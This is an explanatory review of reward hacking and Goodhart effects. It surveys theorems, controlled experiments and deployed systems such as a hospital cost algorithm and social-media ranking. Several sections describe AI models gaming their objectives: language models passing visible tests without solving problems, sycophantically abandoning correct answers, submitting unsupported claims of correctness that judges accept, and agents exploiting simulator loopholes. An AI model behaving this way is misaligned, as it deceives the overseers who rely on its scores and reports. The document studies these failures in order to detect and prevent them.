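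This makes sense because even a crude hint helps someone choose between two ordinary options, and a system under light optimisation pressure mostly makes choices of that kind. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable level of optimisation exists. The improvement may be minute, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't easily tell when she has passed the best point.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. It represents each policy by its visit counts, so that all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction in this solid. A system starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, this also increases the true reward. When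 the system reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ. She should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, she stops when the proxy is rising at less than half that rate. This guarantees that the true reward has not begun to fall. But she often stops too soon, and in the paper's tests the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Knowing θ also requires some way of checking the true reward.

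### What a failed test is worth

Taken at face value, these theorems imply that an analyst could mark every objective as failing without reading it and usually be right. Almost every proxy is hackable. Under the resource assumptions, any objective that omits something people care about can lead to disaster, and every real objective omits something.

Such a verdict would hardly help anyone choose between objectives. Suppose one objective in five would do serious harm in use, and all of those fail the test, along with 95 per cent of the rest. Learning that an objective has failed raises the probability of serious harm from 20 per cent to just under 21 per cent. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial environments, further optimisation lowered the true reward in only 19.3 per cent of experiments, although nearly all their proxies must have been hackable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026),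 an analysis that takes extreme risks seriously, also warns against inferring that every proxy becomes harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the environment and the choices open to the system.

An analyst should therefore report how bad the optimum is and how much optimisation pressure it takes to reach it. For example, another erratic judge might mistakenly give one answer in 1,000 a score of 100, however bad it is, and score the rest correctly. A company generates several answers to each question and gives the user the one she scores highest. In the table, an overrated answer is either worthless, with a quality of 0, or dangerous, with a quality of −1,000. The quality of the other answers follows a standard bell curve.

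| Answers compared | Chance of choosing an overrated one | Average quality if it is worthless | Average quality if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | −1 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 | −14 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | −631 |

The optimum is an overrated answer in both versions, so both fail limit analysis. If overrated answers are merely worthless, comparing 16 answers works well, and even comparing 1,000 is better than taking the first one. If they are dangerous, comparing just 16 is 14 times worse than taking the first one, and the company should not use this judge to choose answers.

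## Controlled experiments: raising the optimisation pressure

The theorems depend on how a proxy's errors are distributed, which nobody knows in advance for a real reward model. Researchers can instead optimise against a real reward model harder and harder and measure how the true score changes. This is expensive, because people would have to judge a huge number of answers at every stage.

### A stand-in for human judges

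In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to compare pairs of answers. Its choices became the training data for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

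They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. They measured the distance from the original model by KL divergence, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

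so comparing 1,000 answers amounts to about 5.9 nats, and comparing 60,000 to about 10.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the original model. The fitted curves are:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its flaws eat into the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

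- best-of-n: d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)
- reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

The table applies the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Gold scores are in standard deviations.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |
| 7 × 10^43 | 100 | −10 |

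Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Nobody has tested anything like the last two rows.

The gold score predicted by the formula keeps falling as d grows, and Gao and colleagues write of an unbounded loss of utility in the limit. This extrapolation can't be literally right for answers of limited length, because there are only finitely many of them and the gold score can't fall below that of the worst one. Best-of-n sampling also has an end point, the single answer with the highest proxy score. Limit analysis is about how good that answer is, and we can't work that out from a curve fitted to the first 10 nats. Gao and colleagues also advise caution, because a more capable system might start to manipulate the proxy deliberately and break the pattern.

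A proxy with unlimited data and size would match the gold model, and the fall would disappear. So, as with Schmidhuber's compressor, the analyst has to keep the reward model fixed and imagine unlimited skill only in writing answers. Even then, the experiment does not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Human raters may prefer an answer that only looks good, and a gold model trained on their choices would learn the same preference.

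### More data and other curves

Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked from up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √(ln M) by only 1.4. For their smallest proxy, ln M fits almost as well, so it is better established that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula.

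They also prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which true scores follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. But the theorem doesn't imply that the true score then falls. The proxy in the proof scores each answer with the best available estimate of its true value, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the average true score. So the fall that Gao and colleagues saw must come from proxies that score unusual answers inaccurately, as well as from a shortage of data.

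*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who describe four curves the true score can follow as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise. A judge who gives every answer ten points too many is inaccurate, but she ranks the answers correctly, so picking her top answer from a larger pool does no harm. If the true score falls before it rises, someone running a short experiment would reject an objective that would rightly pass limit analysis.

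### Sudden drops as agents improve

Gao's gold scores change smoothly, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the true score can also drop abruptly. They trained agents on nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They raised the optimisation pressure mainly by making the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

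Five of the nine objectives led to a lower true reward as agents improved, and for four of those the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. In one case, a computer-controlled car has to merge onto a motorway. The intended goal is short journeys, but the objective is a high average speed. With smaller networks, the car merges and slows the traffic a little. With larger ones, it stops on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway far outnumber it and no longer have to brake, so average speed rises even though the people in the stopped car never reach their destination.

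An analyst could work out this optimum by hand, but not the size of network at which it would appear. She couldn't have predicted the hacking from the results of smaller networks either. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward might have alerted her, because in this case it was negative. But Pan and colleagues also found hacking where the correlation was positive, and there the same check would have wrongly suggested that the proxy was safe.

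The count of five is slightly generous because it includes the insulin agent. That agent reduced the patient's health risk, as its objective required, and counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues treated low cost as the intended goal.

Of the four objectives that did no harm, one rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, in a game that awards points for destroying enemies. Better agents survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so predicting harm because the objective discouraged shooting would have been a false alarm. Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, but nobody could have predicted that from the objective. Another Atari objective gave too little weight to smooth flying. Using larger networks with it did no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose and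 then fell. A finding of no harm therefore applies only to the kind and amount of optimisation pressure that the researchers tried.

Later work partly confirms the idea of a threshold. In a coding environment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking became common only above a certain model size, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hacking rate of just 8 per cent. But newer models don't always hack more. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models on tool-use tasks, in which the newest Claude models never exploited a flaw, while the older DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 per cent of the time. Developers also change their training methods between generations, so a model's date or size is a poor measure of the pressure on any particular objective. Gao and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale, where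 a language model with 6 billion parameters passed its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Models can exploit a flawed objective without being trained on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests leading language models in simple grid worlds, where they score well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden safety goal without any practice at the task. Some of their apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task.

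### Which flaw training finds first

Limit analysis identifies the behaviour that scores highest, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model does. To test how much this matters, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as an unsupported claim to be correct.

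Without intervention, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples. In three control runs with the most vulnerable judge, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps. The judge's flaws were real, and it would have rewarded answers that exploited them, but an analyst who predicted hacking in these runs would have been wrong.

The researchers then taught the model to give the worthless answers at different low rates. They calculated each flaw's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step at the start:

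exposure = answers per step × how often the model gives the worthless answer × how often the judge accepts it

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the exploit with the highest exposure. It was the worthless answer that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, so an analyst who went by acceptance rate alone would have predicted it correctly half the time.

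Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives 256 answers per step. Answer A, which is worthless, makes up 4 per cent of these, and the judge accepts it half the time, for an exposure of 5.1. Answer B makes up only 0.3 per cent, but the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 0.7. B earns more reward on average, but training should find A first. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

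More training sometimes moved the model towards the flaw that gave a higher reward. In six runs, some of them follow-ups, a second exploit became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one other run, the higher-reward answer disappeared from the model's output before it could spread, so training could not reinforce it. The limit was a fair guide to what the model might do next, provided the model still produced the behaviour occasionally.

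#### Failures that come from weakness

In the main runs, exploits became established only on hard problems, those the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, few legitimate answers score anything, so an accepted exploit scores well above the average. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have been on an easy problem.

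This can lead limit analysis to miss a failure. One judge was about 98 per cent accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the worthless answers on 63 and 61 per cent of the problems. A perfect mathematician would have scored higher by solving the problems than by repeating either one. The small model couldn't solve most of the problems, and it exploited this judge in all three hard-problem runs. An analyst who imagined a perfect solver could easily have approved the judge. At most, she would have noticed that worthless answers score the same as correct ones on the problems where the judge accepts them.

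### When a known flaw takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies a tie of this sort in programming exercises. Code that runs earns 0.5 points. It earns another 3 if it passes either the full set of tests or a weaker check that contains a loophole, so an honest solution and a successful hack both score 3.5. Limit analysis can identify the tie, but not which of the two behaviours training will produce.

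Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs on the 0.6-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3. The runs covered 33 recipes and two known loopholes, one in each version of the exercises. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

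The initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, and some that rarely hacked at first reached it quickly. Even with the same starting model, the onset varied with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. The onset also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe, because the model samples its answers at random.

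SimHack itself is a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model in question:

1. For each problem, it starts with the probabilities that the original model's answer is correct, a hack or something else.
2. It draws random answers from those probabilities, following the order and number in the recipe.
3. It raises the probability of behaviours that earn more than the average for that problem and lowers the others. Weights learned from earlier training runs determine how far a result on one problem changes behaviour on the rest.
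4. It repeats this to the end of the run. A hundred simulated runs give a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset of eight recipes for the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3 per cent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes. Predicting five real runs of each recipe from five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67.

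Both methods predicted one of the eight recipes with no error, probably because hacking rarely took over before training ended and runs where it never did all count the final step as their onset. This makes the test look slightly easier than it was. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent and the other method's is 26.9 per cent, so the comparison hardly changes.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to choose four orderings of the problems, then trained real models on them. Hacking took over 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and before it did, the models solved slightly more problems honestly. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. This is probably because the hard problems, which models rarely solve honestly, then come at the end. That fits the finding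 about hard problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*.

The two studies seem to disagree about starting rates because they compare different things. Lyu and colleagues compared several flaws within one run, where everything else is equal, while Deng and colleagues compared whole recipes. Starting rates help to predict which flaw spreads first, but when it spreads also depends on the rest of the training.

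SimHack predicts when a known loophole will dominate, but it can't discover an unknown one because it needs earlier runs with the same loophole and a detector that labels each hack. If a model found a flaw that nobody had thought of, the detector would label its answers "correct" or "other". Limit analysis may suggest a new flaw, but it can't predict when hacking will take over. It gives the same result for all training recipes that share a reward, including those that would finish before hacking took over.

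### Training a model to find the flaws

Another approach is to search for flaws on purpose. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a hacker model to get high scores from a frozen reward model by exploiting its errors. An auditor model learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The hacker is also rewarded for fooling the auditor, so the two improve together. They then train an ordinary model, using the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers.

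Two of the measured failures were sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and code gaming, in which it passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The table shows their rates in per cent before optimisation against the reward model, after ordinary optimisation, and after optimisation with the auditor.

| Model | Sycophancy: before | Ordinary | With auditor | Code gaming: before | Ordinary | With auditor |
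|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.2 | 71.8 | 39.1 | 4.2 | 60.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1 | 67.6 | 36.4 | 3.8 | 56.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.4 | 66.2 | 35.1 | 3.6 | 55.2 | 16.2 |

Ordinary optimisation roughly doubled sycophancy and made code gaming about 15 times as common. The auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy, but code gaming remained four to five times as common as at the start.

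Real ability improved along with the hacking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of programming problems solved on hidden tests rose from 31.6 to 37.1 per cent under ordinary optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its training curves, in which true performance on the coding task collapses below the original model's. The reward and the true score diverged first and most abruptly in code gaming, and only after long training in sycophancy.

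Exploits also spread between tasks. A hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing in its training rewarded flattery. An analyst who took the coding objective to its optimum would have had no reason to think about flattery at all. (Whether such a model has come to value reward itself is a separate question.)

The auditor learns what good answers look like from human preferences, so it may miss flaws in the preferences themselves. If the people who supplied the data liked being flattered, the auditor would mistake some flattery for good answers. A person doing limit analysis can notice this flaw, because she can compare the imagined optimum with what she wants as well as with what the raters chose.

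#### Searching and imagining

A search finds flaws that today's models can reach. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models looked for exploits in 1,860 computer tasks, without seeing the code that checked the results. They succeeded in 409, or 22 per cent. Designers also find flaws by accident when they train against a checker. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a test for AI agents whose automatic checker accepted some bad results. The designers discovered this only after an agent in training had learned to produce such results, and they fixed the problem with an extra check.

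These flaws certainly exist, because a model has exploited them, whereas the molecular smileys were only imagined. But they may not all do damage. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which training with leaky tests changed the results on other problems by only 0.20 points. A search that finds no flaws shows only that the searcher can't yet find any. For example, a test using only Pan's smaller networks would have found nothing wrong with the motorway objective.

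Imagination can go beyond present abilities, but it may land on behaviour that no real system will reach. Mathematics can sometimes limit the guesswork. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with what the designers know about a proxy. They start with a reference policy, some ordinary way of behaving on which the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward. Let P be the new policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how differently the new policy spends its time. Then

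true gain ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r is 0.9 and P is 2. If χ² is 4, the lowest value possible with this P, the true gain is at least 1.8. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.8 if χ² is 9, and to −0.2 if χ² is 25. The proxy score is the same in each case, but as χ² rises, the behaviour gets further from anything the designers have checked. If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee, because the correlation carries no information about such behaviour, and limit analysis has to rely on judgement.

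### Predicting exploits from the specification

Nobody seems to have published the test that the case analyses called for, in which people predict exploits from the objective before training begins. This is a serious gap, because such a test would be the most direct measure of how well limit analysis works. People would have to predict specific exploits, since experienced developers already expect loopholes in most reward functions, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive tests.

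The closest work involving people is about how they design reward functions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for a simulated car, and the researchers counted collisions and other violations in the resulting behaviour. They didn't ask the experts to predict the violations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a checklist that designers can largely apply by inspection, with checks such as whether the reward leaves out a desired outcome and whether it ranks two journeys in the order people would. To find loopholes, however, the paper recommends looking at what trained policies do.

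Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before training in ten follow-up runs and correctly named the first exploit in nine. But they had already measured both the judge and the model, and they were choosing from a known list of flaws.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a language model in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. A model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote plans to score well, without seeing the simulator's list of actions or their outcomes. Its plans included 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes with no training on the task and no feedback, and 61.25 per cent with reinforcement learning and the same number of attempts.

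Reading the rules was enough for the model to find most of the loopholes. That is encouraging for limit analysis, although the first figure probably overstates the model's foresight. News reports and policy papers had already documented the loopholes, and some of these may have been in its training data. The model also made many attempts, and a loophole counted as found if any one of them matched. No one asked it to predict which loophole a trained system would settle on.

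In one of the study's less encouraging checks, the model couldn't reliably tell which of two plans would score higher in the simulator. Limit analysis requires the analyst to think of exploits and then work out whether any of them would score higher than the behaviour she wants.

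## Deployed systems: what followed when metrics were pursued

Unlike laboratory researchers, who can raise optimisation pressure one step at a time, companies change several things at once and publish little about them, so it is harder to tell what a metric caused. Hindsight also makes these cases harder to judge, because once a metric has done harm, it is easy to explain why the harm was inevitable. A case therefore supports limit analysis only if somebody predicted the outcome beforehand, or at least could have predicted it from facts available at the time.

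### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest case comes from American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see its inputs, outputs and objective. According to a later set of slides from SCAN Health Plan, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product reaches 70 million patients a year.

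The software works in three steps:

1. It reads a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race.
2. It predicts the patient's total medical costs for the following year. This prediction is the risk score.
3. The hospital automatically selects patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asks doctors to consider those above the 55th.

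The system was meant to find the sickest patients, but its objective was to predict cost accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the two using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the system's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

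The software predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them.

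#### What a perfect predictor would do

Suppose the software predicted every patient's costs exactly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year, that Black patients cost $1,800 less at every level of illness, and that the programme admits anyone whose costs will reach $12,000.

| Chronic conditions | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000, not admitted | $7,200, not admitted |
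| 4 | $12,000, admitted | $10,200, not admitted |
| 5 | $15,000, admitted | $13,200, admitted |

A Black patient needs five conditions to qualify, one more than a White patient. The cost predictions are all correct, so adding patients to the training data or improving the model could not help. The whole shortfall is due to specification error. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

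Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those the software selected automatically, but they were also much sicker. Comparing only these percentages would have missed the problem, and might even have suggested that the software favoured Black patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected to 46.5 per cent.

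More data can even make such a system worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider what happens when developers give a model an extra piece of information. Let D be the resulting change in its prediction and Y the true outcome. If the model is the best possible predictor of the proxy both before and after, its mean squared error on the true outcome changes by

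E[D²] − 2E[D × Y]

The first term is never negative, so the new information helps only if it moves the predictions far enough towards the truth to offset that term. The main example is arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where there are far more police. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to arrest. A model that knows the neighbourhood correctly predicts more future arrests for that person, and so ranks them as the greater risk even though they probably offend less.

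This doesn't happen if the proxy is just the true outcome plus independent noise. Extra information then generally helps, as with the mildest Goodhart effect. An analyst therefore needs to know why the proxy and the goal differ.

#### Whether anyone could have known

An analyst could have found this flaw without imagining a superintelligence, by asking who would rank highest if the software predicted cost perfectly, and whether equally sick people cost the same. Researchers had known for at least two decades that they didn't. Two of the study's authors had also written about the dangers of mismeasured targets in 2017, but that warning was general, and the study cites no earlier prediction about this product. The case therefore shows only that limit analysis could have found the flaw, not that it did.

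The industry's own checks could not have found this problem, because they did not test the objective itself. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The analysis would also have given only the direction of the harm, not its size. Someone had to look at the records to learn that the gap was $1,801. The verdict depends on the intended goal, because an insurer that wanted only to find expensive patients would have had little reason to complain. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the aim, but point out that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

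#### Changing the target

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
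| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, but the third selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is unusually good evidence that the objective was at fault, because they changed only the objective.

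Human review had much less effect. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. An analyst who assumed doctors would catch the software's mistakes would have been too optimistic.

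The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. A perfect predictor of that count would presumably overlook people who rarely see a doctor.

#### What has happened since

New York regulators wrote to Optum, the software's maker, within days of the study's publication. They told it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, defended the product, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports. A federal rule on discrimination in health care (Federal Register, 2024) now has a section on software that supports decisions about patients. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS, the US health department,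 said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing those on race.

A model with a better target can still make inaccurate predictions. UC Davis Health built its own model to predict hospital stays and emergency visits instead of cost. After a year, its staff found that the model predicted too few of both for African American and Hispanic patients, and they adjusted the threshold for selecting people. Limit analysis would not have revealed this problem, because it assumes a perfect predictor, which would not underestimate any patient's hospital visits.

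Other researchers have worked on finding and correcting bad targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could pick the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) studied the formula that sets payments in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Using data on 4.4 million people, they found that the formula could meet fairer spending targets for minority groups without fitting costs any worse overall.

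### Watch time and meaningful interactions

Recommendation software is harder to judge than software that predicts medical costs, because it can influence the behaviour it measures, whereas predicting a patient's costs doesn't change their illness. It is also harder to judge because the companies keep changing it.

YouTube once favoured videos that got many clicks. The optimum for clicks is an irresistible title and picture, whatever the video contains, and people did make misleading ones. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), explains that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, later wrote that the switch immediately cut views by 20 per cent, a loss the company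 accepted in order to get a better objective.

Watch time has the same kind of bad optimum as minutes watched in the example of the news feed with the provocation dial. Its best-known critics spoke up some years into the metric's use. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, publicly alleged in 2018 that the site's recommendations favoured conspiracy theories and divisive videos. He knew the system well, but he was diagnosing the problem after it had occurred.

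Later experiments offer little support for the idea that recommendations steadily push ordinary viewers to extremes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real people, then had some of them follow YouTube's recommendations. These accounts watched less partisan material than the real people did. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people either slanted or balanced recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube, and found little effect on their political opinions. Their experiments measured the effects of short exposures, so they can't rule out slower changes.

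By then, however, YouTube was no longer maximising watch time alone. Large advertisers had withdrawn in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos. In 2019 the company began recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It also surveys viewers, and counts watch time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars. An analyst who assumed that YouTube maximised only watch time, and so predicted disaster, would have been wrong about this system, but nobody has shown that maximising watch time alone would be harmless.

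#### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", even though he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, Facebook's new objective gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

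Two invented posts show what such a formula favours. A holiday photograph that gets 100 likes and 2 long comments scores 160. A political insult that gets 20 likes, 15 angry emojis and 20 long comments scores 695. Facebook could have worked out from the points that the highest-scoring post would probably be one that starts an argument, because people argue at length with those they disagree with.

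The staff warnings that became public were written after the change. The company's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. This is fairly direct evidence of adversarial Goodhart, though it relies on the party's own estimate.

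Facebook gradually changed the formula. In 2020 it cut the value of an angry emoji to zero, and the Washington Post later reported that Facebook's data scientists then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while people used the site as much as before. If that is right, the additional harmful content had not been increasing activity on the site. But internal notes from the same year record that Zuckerberg did not want to extend another fix if it noticeably reduced the interactions score.

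#### Experiments on ranking

Most experiments compare a feed ranked by software with one that shows the newest posts first. Neither feed is optimal for any simple objective, because real rankings combine many predictions with rules about harmful content.

Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual ranking was keeping people there longer, as Meta, the owner of both, wanted. They also saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. The researchers detected no effect on political polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to suppress misinformation during part of the experiment, so the usual feed may have looked better than it normally would.

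Milli and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring the gap between objective and intended goal. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they asked 806 Twitter users about posts from Twitter's engagement-based feed and from a newest-first feed. Of the political posts in the engagement-based feed, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the newest-first feed. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based feed's posts overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

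Two experiments tested whether feed ranking changes people's political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or unranked feed for seven weeks. Turning the ranking on made people's views on some issues more conservative. Turning it off did not reverse this effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced them to. Neither turning the ranking on nor turning it off significantly affected how people felt about the other party.

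Limit analysis predicted the change in content fairly well, since software that optimises for engagement does select angrier political posts. It predicted the consequences less well. Most of these studies found little or no effect on opinion, and the objective gives no reason to expect that X's ranking would favour conservatives.

#### Courts, advertisers and rival goals

Court findings bear on the question only indirectly. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly. He found that posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of people's time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram. Facebook had said in 2018 that it would put friends and family first, but competition from TikTok's short videos led it away from that aim. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products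 had harmed her as a child. The case concerned many features, including endless scrolling and autoplay, so the verdict doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

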